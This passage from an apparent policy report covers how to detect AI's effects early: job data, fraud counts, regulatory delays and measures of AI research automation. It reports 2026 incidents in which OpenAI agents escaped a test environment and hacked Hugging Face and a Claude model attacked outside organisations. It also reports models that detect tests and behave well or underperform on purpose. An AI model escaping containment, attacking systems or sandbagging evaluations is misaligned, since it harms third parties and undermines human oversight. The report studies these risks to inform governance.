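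Evidence from the next year could count against this view. If a weak economy is what hurts beginners in exposed jobs, their prospects should improve as hiring picks up. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reports that the US recovery has regained some momentum, so this prediction can be tested. A weak economy would not easily explain a gap that kept widening through a recovery. The view would also be harder to defend if complete national records showed a gap as large as ADP's after adjusting for education, or if large Danish adopters, which employ enough people to move the national total, began to fall below their earlier path as small ones have.

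The other reading is that the effects are real but not yet visible, and Humlum and Vestergaard hold a version of it. They found that earnings and hours had barely changed but the work itself had changed a good deal. At workplaces with chatbot initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks such as checking AI's output, and most users spent the time they saved on other work. They compare this with economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

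Economists call the likely mechanism a productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend months on training and redesigning their work. Statisticians count those hours but do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity is low at first and rises later, when staff use the know-how to produce more. The data also reflect little of what the newest agents can do, because Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in 2024 and even the latest payroll data stop in June 2026.

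This reading can explain any flat figure by predicting a later rise, so it needs dates by which the rise should appear. The Danish firms that started using AI in 2023 will have used it for four years by the end of 2027. If the J-curve is right, their productivity should soon be pulling ahead of similar firms'. A junior hiring gap that narrowed while AI use kept rising would also count against the J-curve, as would weak national productivity growth. If AI were used in about 14% of US working hours by August 2027, as the 2025 trend implies, and made those hours 20% more productive, it would be adding about a percentage point a year to productivity growth. If productivity then grew by only 1% a year, all other improvements combined would be adding almost nothing.

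A few months of data from a single fast indicator should not change anyone's mind either way. In the *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, the gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from −40% in July to −29% in September, but AI did not become much less of a threat to jobs in those two months.

### Counting AI-enabled fraud

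Fraud is a useful comparison because criminals can use AI without waiting for an organisation to change its routines. A language model can write a convincing message in many languages, and other software can imitate a voice or a face. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in 2024 that it had lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the other participants were fake.

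The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* shows that complaints from the public fell from about 880,000 in 2023 to 860,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. The number of complaints alone would have made the problem seem to be shrinking. The average loss per complaint rose from about $14,000 to $19,000, as might happen if AI made scams more persuasive. But losses involving cryptocurrency rose by $3.7 billion, about nine tenths of the total increase. Criminals may have used AI in many of those scams too, and the totals do not separate the effect of AI from that of cryptocurrency.

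Fraud victims often cannot tell whether AI was used, because a well-written email could come from a person or a model. The better the imitation, the less likely anyone is to report it as AI. In an invented example, criminals commit 1,000 AI-enabled frauds in one year, and 30% of them are counted as AI-enabled. The next year, the number of frauds doubles but better fakes cut that share to 15%, so the count is still 300.

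Incident counts can also rise faster than harm does. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database depends largely on news coverage, so the number grows when journalists take more interest in AI as well as when AI causes more harm. It also covers many kinds of harm, from faulty products to fake images, so a change in the total could come from any of them.

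Incident reports are good evidence that a type of attack is possible, and they give a minimum for how often it happens. They are much weaker evidence of a trend unless the share of cases that people detect and report stays about the same. Banks could investigate a random sample of their fraud cases each quarter, using the same methods each time, to estimate what share involve a given type of attack. This would still miss frauds that customers never notice.

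## How long do governments take to act once there is a signal?

New laws usually take more than a year to pass and often don't apply for another year or two, but the timing varies widely. The US Congress passed its main Covid relief package 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Parts of the EU's AI Act will apply more than seven years after the European Commission proposed it.

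### How long laws and rules usually take

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council (ministers from the national governments) must approve the same text. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, this took an average of 17 months for laws that passed at first reading and 39 months for those that needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). In that term, 86% passed at first reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025), because the institutions settle their differences in three-way negotiations called trilogues. The overall average was therefore about 20 months.

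The count starts when the Commission publishes its proposal, so it excludes the time officials spend preparing the text. For the AI Act, the Commission published a discussion paper 14 months before the proposal.

About 3% of bills in the US Congress from 2009 to 2019 became law, according to *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024). For the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the legislative database LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 measures, including resolutions, of which 275 completed the legislative process. The tracking service Legis1 counted 101 new laws in the first 534 days of the current Congress. These figures make changing the law look harder than it is, because members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass. Leaders also fold bills into one another, so some proposals become law in bills that don't bear their sponsors' names, according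 to Roll Call's *It Can Take Years for a Lawmaker to Get a Bill Enacted* (2018).

The average time US bills take to become law would not be very informative. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the process as "rarely predictable". A bill that has not passed expires when the two-year Congress ends, so no law can take longer than two years from introduction, even if its sponsors have been trying to pass it for ten years. The end of a Congress also acts as a deadline. Pew Research Center found that 151 of the 344 laws from the 2019–2020 Congress passed in its last two months.

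Many laws leave the details to an agency, which then has to write a regulation. GAO found that the 16 US regulations it examined took about four years on average. The advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years for "economically significant" rules, roughly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. But Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports that those finished in 2016 had taken 3.8 years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* adds that rules took 4.4 years when the agency first published an advance notice asking for comments, and 4.7 years when it also had to study the effects on small businesses.

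Those extra steps may not cause the delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that an advance notice may just be a sign of a complicated or contentious rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* objects more generally that critics of slow rulemaking argue from anecdotes. US agencies publish over 2,000 final regulations a year, by GAO's count, and can skip the usual public comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency. But a first set of binding rules for AI developers would probably be complicated and contentious, so the longer averages are the better guide. If Congress took one year to pass a law calling for such rules and the agency then took 4.4 years to issue them, they would take effect about five and a half years after the bill was introduced, including the 60 days that GAO says a major rule must normally wait.

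### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. That is more than twice the average for EU laws passed at first reading, as the Act was. METR found that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows almost fiftyfold in 39 months.

Part of the reason is that the technology changed while lawmakers were still negotiating. The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This made sense for a program with one purpose but fitted badly with a large language model, which can both screen job applicants and write poems, and whose developer may not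 know about either use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the EU's national governments adopted their common position on the AI Act six days later. They had already noticed that the bill lacked rules for general-purpose AI, but their text left the Commission to work out most of the duties after the law had passed. Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. In the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted because they feared for their own AI companies and preferred codes of conduct. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and respect copyright, and developers of the most capable ones would also have to assess and reduce serious risks.

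ChatGPT probably delayed the EU's AI Act. But because the bill was still being negotiated, lawmakers were able to agree on rules for general-purpose models about a year after the public first saw what these models could do. If the Act had passed in 2022, the EU would have needed a new proposal, and those take longer than that on average.

Implementation then took longer than the decision had. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act had come into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement of these duties began 24 months after that, for a total of 44 months.

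The high-risk rules will take longer still. Rules for uses such as hiring, education and border control were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys in August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and other support tools are ready first, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Slow progress on standards is not unusual. An international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years, which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

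There is a reasonable case for the postponement, because a company can't easily show that its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, a member who helped steer the change through Parliament, as saying that it was about "establishing legal certainty" while keeping the Act's structure. But an insurer that screens job applicants with AI will not face these duties until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

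### Three faster laws

The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The ban was one of the fastest in AI regulation. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make such images of real people. Euronews (2026) reports that Grok generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent.

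The Commission already had a suitable bill before Parliament, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. In March 2026 members of Parliament added a ban on nudification to their version, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May, which the European Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) as coming "only five months" after the proposal. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. The decision therefore took about seven months from the scandal, and implementation took another four.

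The bill had a deadline unrelated to nudification. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* notes that the EU wanted the bill passed before 2 August 2026, because otherwise the high-risk rules would have started to apply on the old date. The harm was also easy to prove, since anyone could see the images and the chatbot that had made them. Nobody had to wait for statistics or separate AI's effect from that of interest rates. Few politicians also wanted to defend the apps.

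The ban may take longer to have its full effect. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, it covers systems meant for making such images and systems that lack "reasonable safety measures" to prevent their creation, and regulators will have to decide what is reasonable. One national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. But fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so many companies may comply without waiting for a test case.

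California passed its law on advanced AI models, SB 53, nearly as quickly. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

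Nine months for the decision and three for implementation is fast, but Wiener was building on an earlier bill. Newsom had vetoed that stricter bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before signing SB 53, and had then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended transparency requirements much like those Wiener added to SB 53 in July 2025. The decision took about 20 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, the same as the average for EU laws. Implementation was short because several leading developers already published similar safety policies and no agency had to write detailed rules before the main duties could take effect.

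The US CARES Act of March 2020 was much faster than either. It provided about $2.2 trillion in relief to households, firms and hospitals. Republican leaders introduced their version in the Senate on 19 March, the Senate passed the final bill 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later. (The official record suggests a wait of 14 months, because Congress put the text into an unrelated bill on health insurance taxes from January 2019.)

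The senators voted without waiting for a societal indicator. The next morning, the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefits in one week, by far the most on record at the time. The senators already knew that states were closing businesses, and nobody doubted what was causing the job losses.

Money then went out quickly wherever a payment system existed. By mid-April the tax authority was sending up to $1,200 each to people whose bank details it had from their tax returns. Congress made the extra unemployment benefit a flat $600 a week largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Many states took weeks longer to set up a new programme for self-employed people, who usually cannot claim unemployment benefit.

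Later in 2020 the same Congress acted much more slowly. Pew describes a months-long standoff over further relief before the November election, and Congress passed a $900 billion bill only in December. By then members had far better data on the virus and the economy than in March, but they no longer agreed on how much to spend or on whom.

### The signals of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model's ability to hack into computer systems had improved sharply. It gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their own software. On 9 June, as Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

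This gave governments about two months between the warning and the wider release. Of the laws described above, only the CARES Act could have been passed in that time. The EU already had rules for such models, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August. The evidence also took time to assess. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review by Epoch AI, came out in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the evidence of a practical gain in finding them was less certain. The US government's response remained largely informal. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that the administration was doing some testing of advanced AI "informally" and that a law should give it a firmer legal basis.

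The second signal was an actual attack. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

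State officials responded first. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September, served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on 30 September and sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI's announcement. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

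California has sued to have a court order OpenAI to change its practices, but a binding decision could take years if the company contests the case.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. In October it asked OpenAI for more information about the break-in, and asked Anthropic about tests in which a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

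The US Congress did the least. On 14 September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House was about to recess until early November, and that some Democrats wanted it to stay until it passed AI safeguards. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bills, none of which had enough support to pass. One, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Others would set up a federal testing programme or require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

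By the end of September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In early December the main safety bills were still in committee. Three House members were setting up a caucus on AI safety to help Congress move faster, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A new Congress meets in January, so any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. This has already happened to Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, who were working in September on a bill that builds on one they got through committee in the previous Congress.

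The table gives the dates for each case and the delays, which are in months unless stated otherwise. An EU law counts as decided on the day it came into force. For cases that are still open, the delay runs to early December 2026.

| Case | Starting point | Binding decision | Takes effect | Decision delay | Implementation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2024 | Enforcement from August 2026 | 20 | 24 |
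| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 39 | 40 |
| EU nudification ban | Grok scandal, about January 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 7 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 3 |
| CARES Act | Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | First payments, mid-April 2020 | 16 days | 2 to 3 weeks |
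| Mythos Preview, US Congress | April 2026 | None | None | About 8 so far | Not started |
| Hugging Face, California | 21 July 2026 | None (lawsuit 16 November) | None | More than 4 so far | Not started |
| Hugging Face, European Commission | 21 July 2026 | None (information requests in October) | None | More than 4 so far | Not started |

No single event prompted the high-risk rules or SB 53, so the decision delay for each is measured from a bill and understates the true delay.

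In the invented example above, the warning time was 80, 23 or 13 months, depending on whether job losses from AI doubled every 24, 7 or 4 months. A response that took as long as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (44 months) would be in time only in the slowest case. One as fast as the nudification ban (11 months) or SB 53 (12 months) would just be in time even in the fastest case. But a ban or a reporting duty is much simpler to put into effect than a retraining programme, which needs staff, money and places to send people.

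### Evidence, agreement and legal power

Better indicators would shorten these delays only where a lack of evidence caused them. For the nudification ban and the CARES Act, lawmakers had enough evidence almost at once and agreed on what to do. They had better evidence for the second Covid relief bill than for the first, but it took far longer because they no longer agreed on what to do.

Limited evidence was a larger part of the problem with Mythos Preview, because outsiders had to judge a model that few of them could use. It was also a problem after the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had announced the attack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record, and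 nobody could have learned of them from a societal indicator.

Congress mainly lacked agreement, and some of its leaders dispute the evidence. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". They could fairly argue that the break-in showed poor security at one company rather than a danger to everyone. A more serious incident might change their minds or persuade enough of their colleagues.

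Many members of Congress who accept that there is a danger still disagree about the remedy. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal to override state laws has put off some Democrats and some advocates of AI safety. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Several Republicans want industry to take the lead. Sponsors also differ over whether the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department should be in charge. Another year of incident reports would not settle these disagreements. A poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, but Congress could still deadlock over every particular bill.

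The Commission may lack the legal power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers dispute that the Act reaches so far. More evidence about what the agents did would help the Commission prove its case, but would not help a court decide whether the exemption applies.

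Where a government already has the power, it can act much sooner. Bonta needed no new statute because his lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, both of which predate ChatGPT by decades. He sued just under four months after OpenAI's announcement, while SB 53 took nine months just to pass. The subpoena power also shortened the observation delay, because investigators could demand information that OpenAI had not published. His office also already knew the company. In 2025 Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring on condition that it accept binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

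The Grok scandal followed the same pattern. In late January 2026, within weeks of the first reports, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which has governed large online platforms since 2023. The specific ban on nudification took until December. The Commission could use the older law quickly because it requires platforms to manage risks whatever technology creates them.

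Trump made a version of this argument in September, when he wrote that the US already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud and hacking, are indeed already illegal. But an existing power shortens the delay only if officials use it, and it may not fit the harm well. California can ask for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted, for example, one violation for each person the company misled, and the order to change its practices would matter more than the fine. Still, general laws mostly let a government respond after the harm, whereas the AI Act's duties are meant to make developers reduce the risk beforehand.

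Existing powers also help much less with job losses than with misconduct by companies. An attorney general can sue an AI developer under an old law, but cannot give a displaced claims handler six more months of unemployment benefits or pay for a training course. Such spending generally needs a new vote in the legislature, unless an earlier law already provides for it. A government can prepare the payment system in advance, as the US tax authority in effect had by 2020, but it will still have to wait for that vote.

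## Can measurements of AI systems and AI companies give earlier warning?

Capability comes before use, and use before changes in employment, so results from tests of AI systems should change before job statistics do. In March 2023, researchers published ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could take over, and these gave some early warning. More than two years later, the American payroll study found that hiring of young people had weakened in the occupations with high ratings. But the ratings did not show when this would happen or how large the effect would be, and the same analysis in Finland found no displacement.

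A leading indicator is useful only if it changes early enough for a government to act, predicts the particular effect the government cares about, and is visible to policymakers when it changes.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a harm becomes hard to undo 20 months after the change begins and that a government needs 24 months to decide and implement a response. The warning then has to arrive more than 4 months before the change begins. A test score that rises 6 months before the change would be early enough if it were published immediately, but if the company publishes it 3 months late, the warning comes a month too late. A prompt signal is also of little use if it often rises without any effect following, because it won't help a labour ministry decide whether to hire caseworkers.

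### RAND's two tables

Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare the available measures in two tables, one of which rates the "robustness" of six signals of how soon AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for better AI, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are a biased sample |
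| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | May break if training methods change |
| Predictions of a specific date | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No consensus across disciplines |

(Scaling laws are the regular pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data.)

The ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. Even the independence is doubtful, because Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic forecasts attract funding and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, so their errors may be correlated. If forecasts bring in money that buys chips, one shared belief could make all three highly rated signals rise together. Forecasts of economic impact, which a labour ministry would most like to rely on, have the lowest rating.

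Computing power and investment change early, since companies order chips and build data centres well before they train models in them. They are also easy to track, because listed companies report their capital spending every quarter. But a new data centre does not show whether the next model will be much better than the last one, or whether it will be good at handling insurance claims or finding software flaws.

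How a company uses its computers is more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how much computing power a company uses to run models internally, because growing internal use could mean AI is doing more of the research. It also suggests tracking computing's share of spending on research and development (R&D). A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a share of 80%. A rise to 90% might mean AI was replacing researchers, or only that chips had become more expensive. Only the companies know these figures, though outsiders can estimate some of them.

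RAND's other table covers capabilities and contains no ratings. It lists five things to monitor:

- performance on reasoning problems unlike those in the training data
- the share of AI research and engineering that AI does, and its contribution to new research directions
- productivity gains and how deeply firms adopt AI
- the cost of training runs, and whether spending more keeps improving the results
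- performance on tests relevant to national security, such as hacking and biology

Sarma and colleagues match most of these indicators to a disagreement among forecasters. For example, if AI took over a large share of AI research, that would support the view that AI progress will speed itself up. They intend the table as an aid to regular assessment and warn against treating its indicators as automatic triggers.

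Such assessments go out of date quickly. The table describes the best models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but another chapter of the same publication reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% in February 2026. An OECD overview comparing AI with human skills rates the systems of November 2024. At a doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that AI can complete would have doubled nearly six times since then.

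### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmark scores rise early, often before a product exists, but they stop rising once AI systems get nearly everything right, even if the systems keep improving. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce research results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

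Saturated tests can hide the change officials are looking for. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. Two months later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had improved sharply. The saturated tests could not have measured the size of that improvement.

A high score can also overstate a model's ability. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. Companies also have some control over what they submit. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, and that OpenAI had funded a mathematics benchmark and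 had access to most of its problems before announcing a score on it.

Using new test questions every month, or having outsiders keep the questions secret, makes it harder to memorise answers or tune a model to the test, but it doesn't make the tasks more like real work. For example, a benchmark of insurance claims might contain complete files, each with a known right answer, while a claims handler spends much of the day finding out what is missing from the file.

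### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Capability tests predict security harms better than job losses, because a criminal can use a model without first reorganising a firm around it.

A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes several types of test, including bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. Bottleneck assessments test the specific abilities that experts consider most relevant to an attack. Threat simulations imitate a realistic attack, which should predict the harm better, but testers have to keep the simulation safe and run it often enough to get a reliable result. The report also discusses testing during development, including how to choose which training runs need closer examination. A test just before release comes late if the company's staff have already been using the model for months. Incidents can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into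 Hugging Face during internal testing.

Chan and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so tests for misbehaviour may underestimate how often a model would misbehave in real use. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model cannot fake an ability to break into a system, but it might behave well only when it detects a test, or fail on purpose at a task it could do.

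### What Ajeya Cotra would have companies report

If a company built a model that greatly sped up its own research and kept that model private, its next models would arrive sooner than outsiders expected, and no public test would have given a warning. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 before she joined METR, Ajeya Cotra discussed what companies could report to prevent such a surprise.

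Cotra's most modest proposal is that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months. At present they mostly publish scores when they release a model. A jump in hacking ability would then stay hidden for at most about three months, plus the time needed to prepare the figures. Companies don't regard benchmark scores as especially sensitive, so this should be relatively easy to agree on. But because benchmarks saturate, Cotra doubts that scores alone would lead anyone to raise an alarm.

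She also wants to know what share of a company's pull requests AI both writes and reviews. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before it goes in. If AI wrote 800 of a company's 1,000 pull requests and reviewed 300 of those 800, the share would be 30%. As the share rises, the pace of work depends less on human attention, and people have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

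AI companies already announce how much of their code AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports figures of 75% or more for new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But this share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that without using any of the engineer's time, the engineer becomes only about 1.6 times as productive. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, adds that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value, and its guess is that even a 90% share would less than double productivity.

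Nobody publishes Cotra's combined figure for a major AI company, but public projects offer a rough substitute. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews anyone can read. Developers were producing more code and receiving fewer human review comments per line, and automated accounts received far fewer still. This evidence is only suggestive, because fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved.

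Another of Cotra's measures is how much authority AI has over higher-level decisions. If people still have to approve every experiment, research can go only as fast as they can read the proposals. Authority is harder to count than pull requests, but Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could list the actions its AI systems may take without human approval, and survey staff about AI's role each time they make a major decision, such as starting a large training run.

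Finally, Cotra wants companies to run randomised trials on themselves, giving a new AI tool to some teams before others and comparing how much they get done. She considers observed productivity the best measure, though she calls it "a very late but also very clear signal". Her list therefore involves a trade-off, because the benchmark scores that arrive first are the least informative about real work, and the most informative measure, productivity, may arrive when the acceleration is well under way.

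### METR's productivity trials

METR has run two trials of AI's effect on productivity with outside programmers who work on open-source software. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet METR's own benchmark had recently shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours. METR was concerned that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general (METR, 2025). The two findings are compatible, because the trial's developers were experienced and already knew their projects. But anyone who had used the benchmark to predict these developers' productivity would have wrongly predicted a speedup.

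The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new developers took 4% less.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
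| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial is statistically distinguishable from no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

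For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer kept the long task out of the trial, METR would measure no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

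This kind of trial works less well as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Cotra's idea of a staggered rollout inside a company would avoid part of the problem, since the teams waiting for a new tool could keep their existing AI tools. It would measure only what the new tool adds, but that is useful for tracking acceleration.

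### AI's share of AI research

Sarma and colleagues call how much AI speeds up AI research the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. It is mainly useful for estimating how much warning time is left, since faster growth in capabilities could shorten that time for many harms at once. It does not show which jobs or systems are at risk.

Staff surveys are the cheapest way to measure how much AI speeds up work, but people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and calls surveys flawed but useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among other problems, the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough.

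Even with an accurate survey of staff productivity, estimating how much AI progress had sped up would take a lot of judgment. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times more than it already had for AI progress as a whole to double in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that staff working about 5 times as fast would be enough, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times. A reported fourfold gain would therefore be nearly enough for a doubling by Redwood's estimate but far from enough by Anthropic's.

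More direct measures appeared in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. As of August, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. OpenAI has published similar figures, but neither company has proposed a level at which it would slow down.

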